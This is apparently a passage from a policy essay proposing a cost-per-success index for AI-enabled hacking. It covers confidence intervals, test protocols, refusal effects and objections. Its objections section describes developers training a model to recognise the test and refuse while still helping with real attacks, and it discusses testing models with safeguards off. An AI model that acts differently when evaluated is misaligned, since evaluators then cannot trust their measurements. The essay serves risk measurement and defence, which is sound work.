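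These figures are much less certain than they look. The calculation starts from Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every result scales with that estimate, so its range alone means the extra harm could be anywhere from $14 billion to $136 billion, and the permitted access anywhere from 7.4% to 0.7%. The team says it chose the other inputs itself, and it set the benefits of AI for defence to zero. About 73% of the extra harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most advanced. The $1 billion in the law also refers to a single incident, not the total from a year of small ones.

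The conclusion that open sale would exceed $1 billion holds across the whole range of starting figures, but it still depends on the team's guesses about how much AI increases attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold that does not rely on a dollar figure. A model would trigger extra safeguards once it completed AISI's 32-step practice attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using up to 100 million tokens per run.

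The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the type of interval chosen, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still trigger them. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the safeguards in 40% of ten-run tests.

A threshold based on cost would be more meaningful but would need more runs. Suppose safeguards applied to any model that could complete the attack for less than $5,000 on average, roughly what the NorForge hacker spent on tokens. If each run costs $100, one success in ten runs gives an estimated average cost of $1,000, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about $200 to $40,000. Five successes in 50 runs give the same estimate with a range of about $460 to $3,000, all of it below the threshold.

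### A workable protocol

A team tracking costs could start with about ten complete attacks on private copies of real systems, each with a fixed end point, such as reading a customer database. The tasks should stay secret, because a model trained on the solution will make the attack look too cheap. The team would replace a few targets each year, testing the old and new versions together as in the shop example.

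The indicator would report the cost per success for every task, including the cost of failed runs. In one of Irregular's tests, that figure was $965, although a successful run cost only $7.15. The team should also publish token counts and record any human help. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI can transform the economics of hacking by speeding up the hardest steps while a person directs the rest. A test that allowed only fully independent agents would miss this effect.

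Even a simple indicator, such as cost per solved challenge, is easy to miscalculate. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each, with a fixed spending limit per run. It reports $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model. But it seems to divide the bill for all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. One round of DeepSeek v4 Pro, at a limit of $0.75 per run, could have cost at most about $29, yet the bill was $64.58. If so, the true costs per success were a third of those reported, about 39 cents for GPT-5.5 and 48 cents for DeepSeek v4 Flash. The comparison between models still holds, but combining these figures with another team's would show a threefold change in cost that never happened.

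Refusals can also distort the figures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, but it refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the other 11. A refusal adds almost nothing to the total cost, so a model that refuses most runs can still have a low cost per success. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused every run, so it had no cost per success. Its safeguards worked in this test, but the result doesn't measure its ability. The protocol should therefore test models as sold and, where developers allow it, with safeguards off. The cost for models as sold should include whatever an attacker would spend on dealing with refusals.

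The team should test at least the most capable model, the cheapest competent one and the best open-weight one. It should try several spending limits and publish the lowest cost per success it finds. The limit can greatly affect which tasks a model completes. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks it could handle from about 3 hours of human work to 10.5 hours.

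Defences have to be realistic, which is probably the hardest part. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it plans to add active defences to its practice networks. Alarms would raise the cost per success a great deal. If 100 runs at $10 each produce ten break-ins, the cost per success is $100. If alarms let staff stop seven of those break-ins, it rises to $333.

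Repeating all this every three months would be affordable but not cheap. If ten of 100 runs succeed and each run costs $10, the true cost per success could be from about $57 to $204, a range too wide to detect a halving. If 40 of 400 runs succeed, the range narrows to about $75 to $140. Running ten tasks 400 times each on three models, at $10 a run, would cost $120,000 a quarter in tokens, plus pay for the people who build the targets.

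### Reading the index beside other evidence

The same team, or a government agency, should publish the costs beside counts of real attacks. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period before counting anything. For example, the question could be "Among British online shops that take card payments, how many had an intruder reach customer data this quarter?" rather than "How many AI attacks were there?", which is too vague. The more specific question would give a number to compare with the cost of attacking a copy of such a shop.

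The counts will be only as good as the reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities, so such reporting is still largely a plan. Criminal market prices, such as those in the Cambridge account index, can help show which stage is holding attackers back.

| Measured cost per success | Real attacks | Criminal market prices | Plausible explanation |
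|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | No change | Attackers haven't adopted the new tools, or something else limits them |
| Falls | Rise | Access to hacked networks gets cheaper | Criminals are using cheaper break-ins and selling the results |
| Falls | Rise | Fake accounts or money mules get more expensive | More attackers are competing for something AI can't supply |
| No change | Rise | No change | Reporting has improved, or the cause has nothing to do with AI |

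None of these patterns would prove the explanation beside it, but a cost series would let researchers check whether the attacks that increased were the ones that had become cheaper.

### Objections

Publishing the index might encourage attacks, because a criminal who learns that one kind of break-in now costs a tenth as much as last year has a good reason to try it. The publisher can reduce this risk by keeping the methods and targets secret and by delaying the details until defenders have had time to act. Professional criminals probably already know roughly what their attacks cost, but many potential victims don't. Murphy and Stone think that firms neglect security partly because they assume nobody will bother to attack them, and a published price of $50 might change their minds. This argument doesn't apply to biological weapons, where very few people need the warning and one extra attacker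 could be catastrophic. Governments should keep any cost estimates for those weapons secret.

Developers might also train their models to do well on the index instead of making them safer. A model could learn to recognise the test and refuse, while still helping with a real attack that looks slightly different. Some companies might prefer their model to show a low cost of hacking, since that would also attract security teams. Keeping the tasks secret, replacing them regularly and using independent testers would make the results harder to manipulate. Testing with safeguards off would also help, although the developer has to agree to that unless the model is open-weight. If the cost changes much more on old tasks than on new ones, testers should suspect that a developer has trained for the test.

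The hardest objection to answer is that a model may cross a threshold before anyone measures it. A model can change without getting a new name. AISI first saw Mythos Preview complete its 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the same model did so in six. If the cost of a run stayed the same, the cost per success halved. Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used better supporting software to reveal hacking abilities that pre-release tests had missed.

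Officials can allow for delay by acting early. If costs fall tenfold a year and a published figure can be six months old, the true cost may already be a third of the published one. Anyone who wants to act before a break-in costs $100 would need to act when the index shows about $320. Testing the best closed models also gives some early warning, because Lyptus Research found that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind them. But that helps only against criminals who depend on open-weight models, and the NorForge hacker appears to have used Claude Code too.
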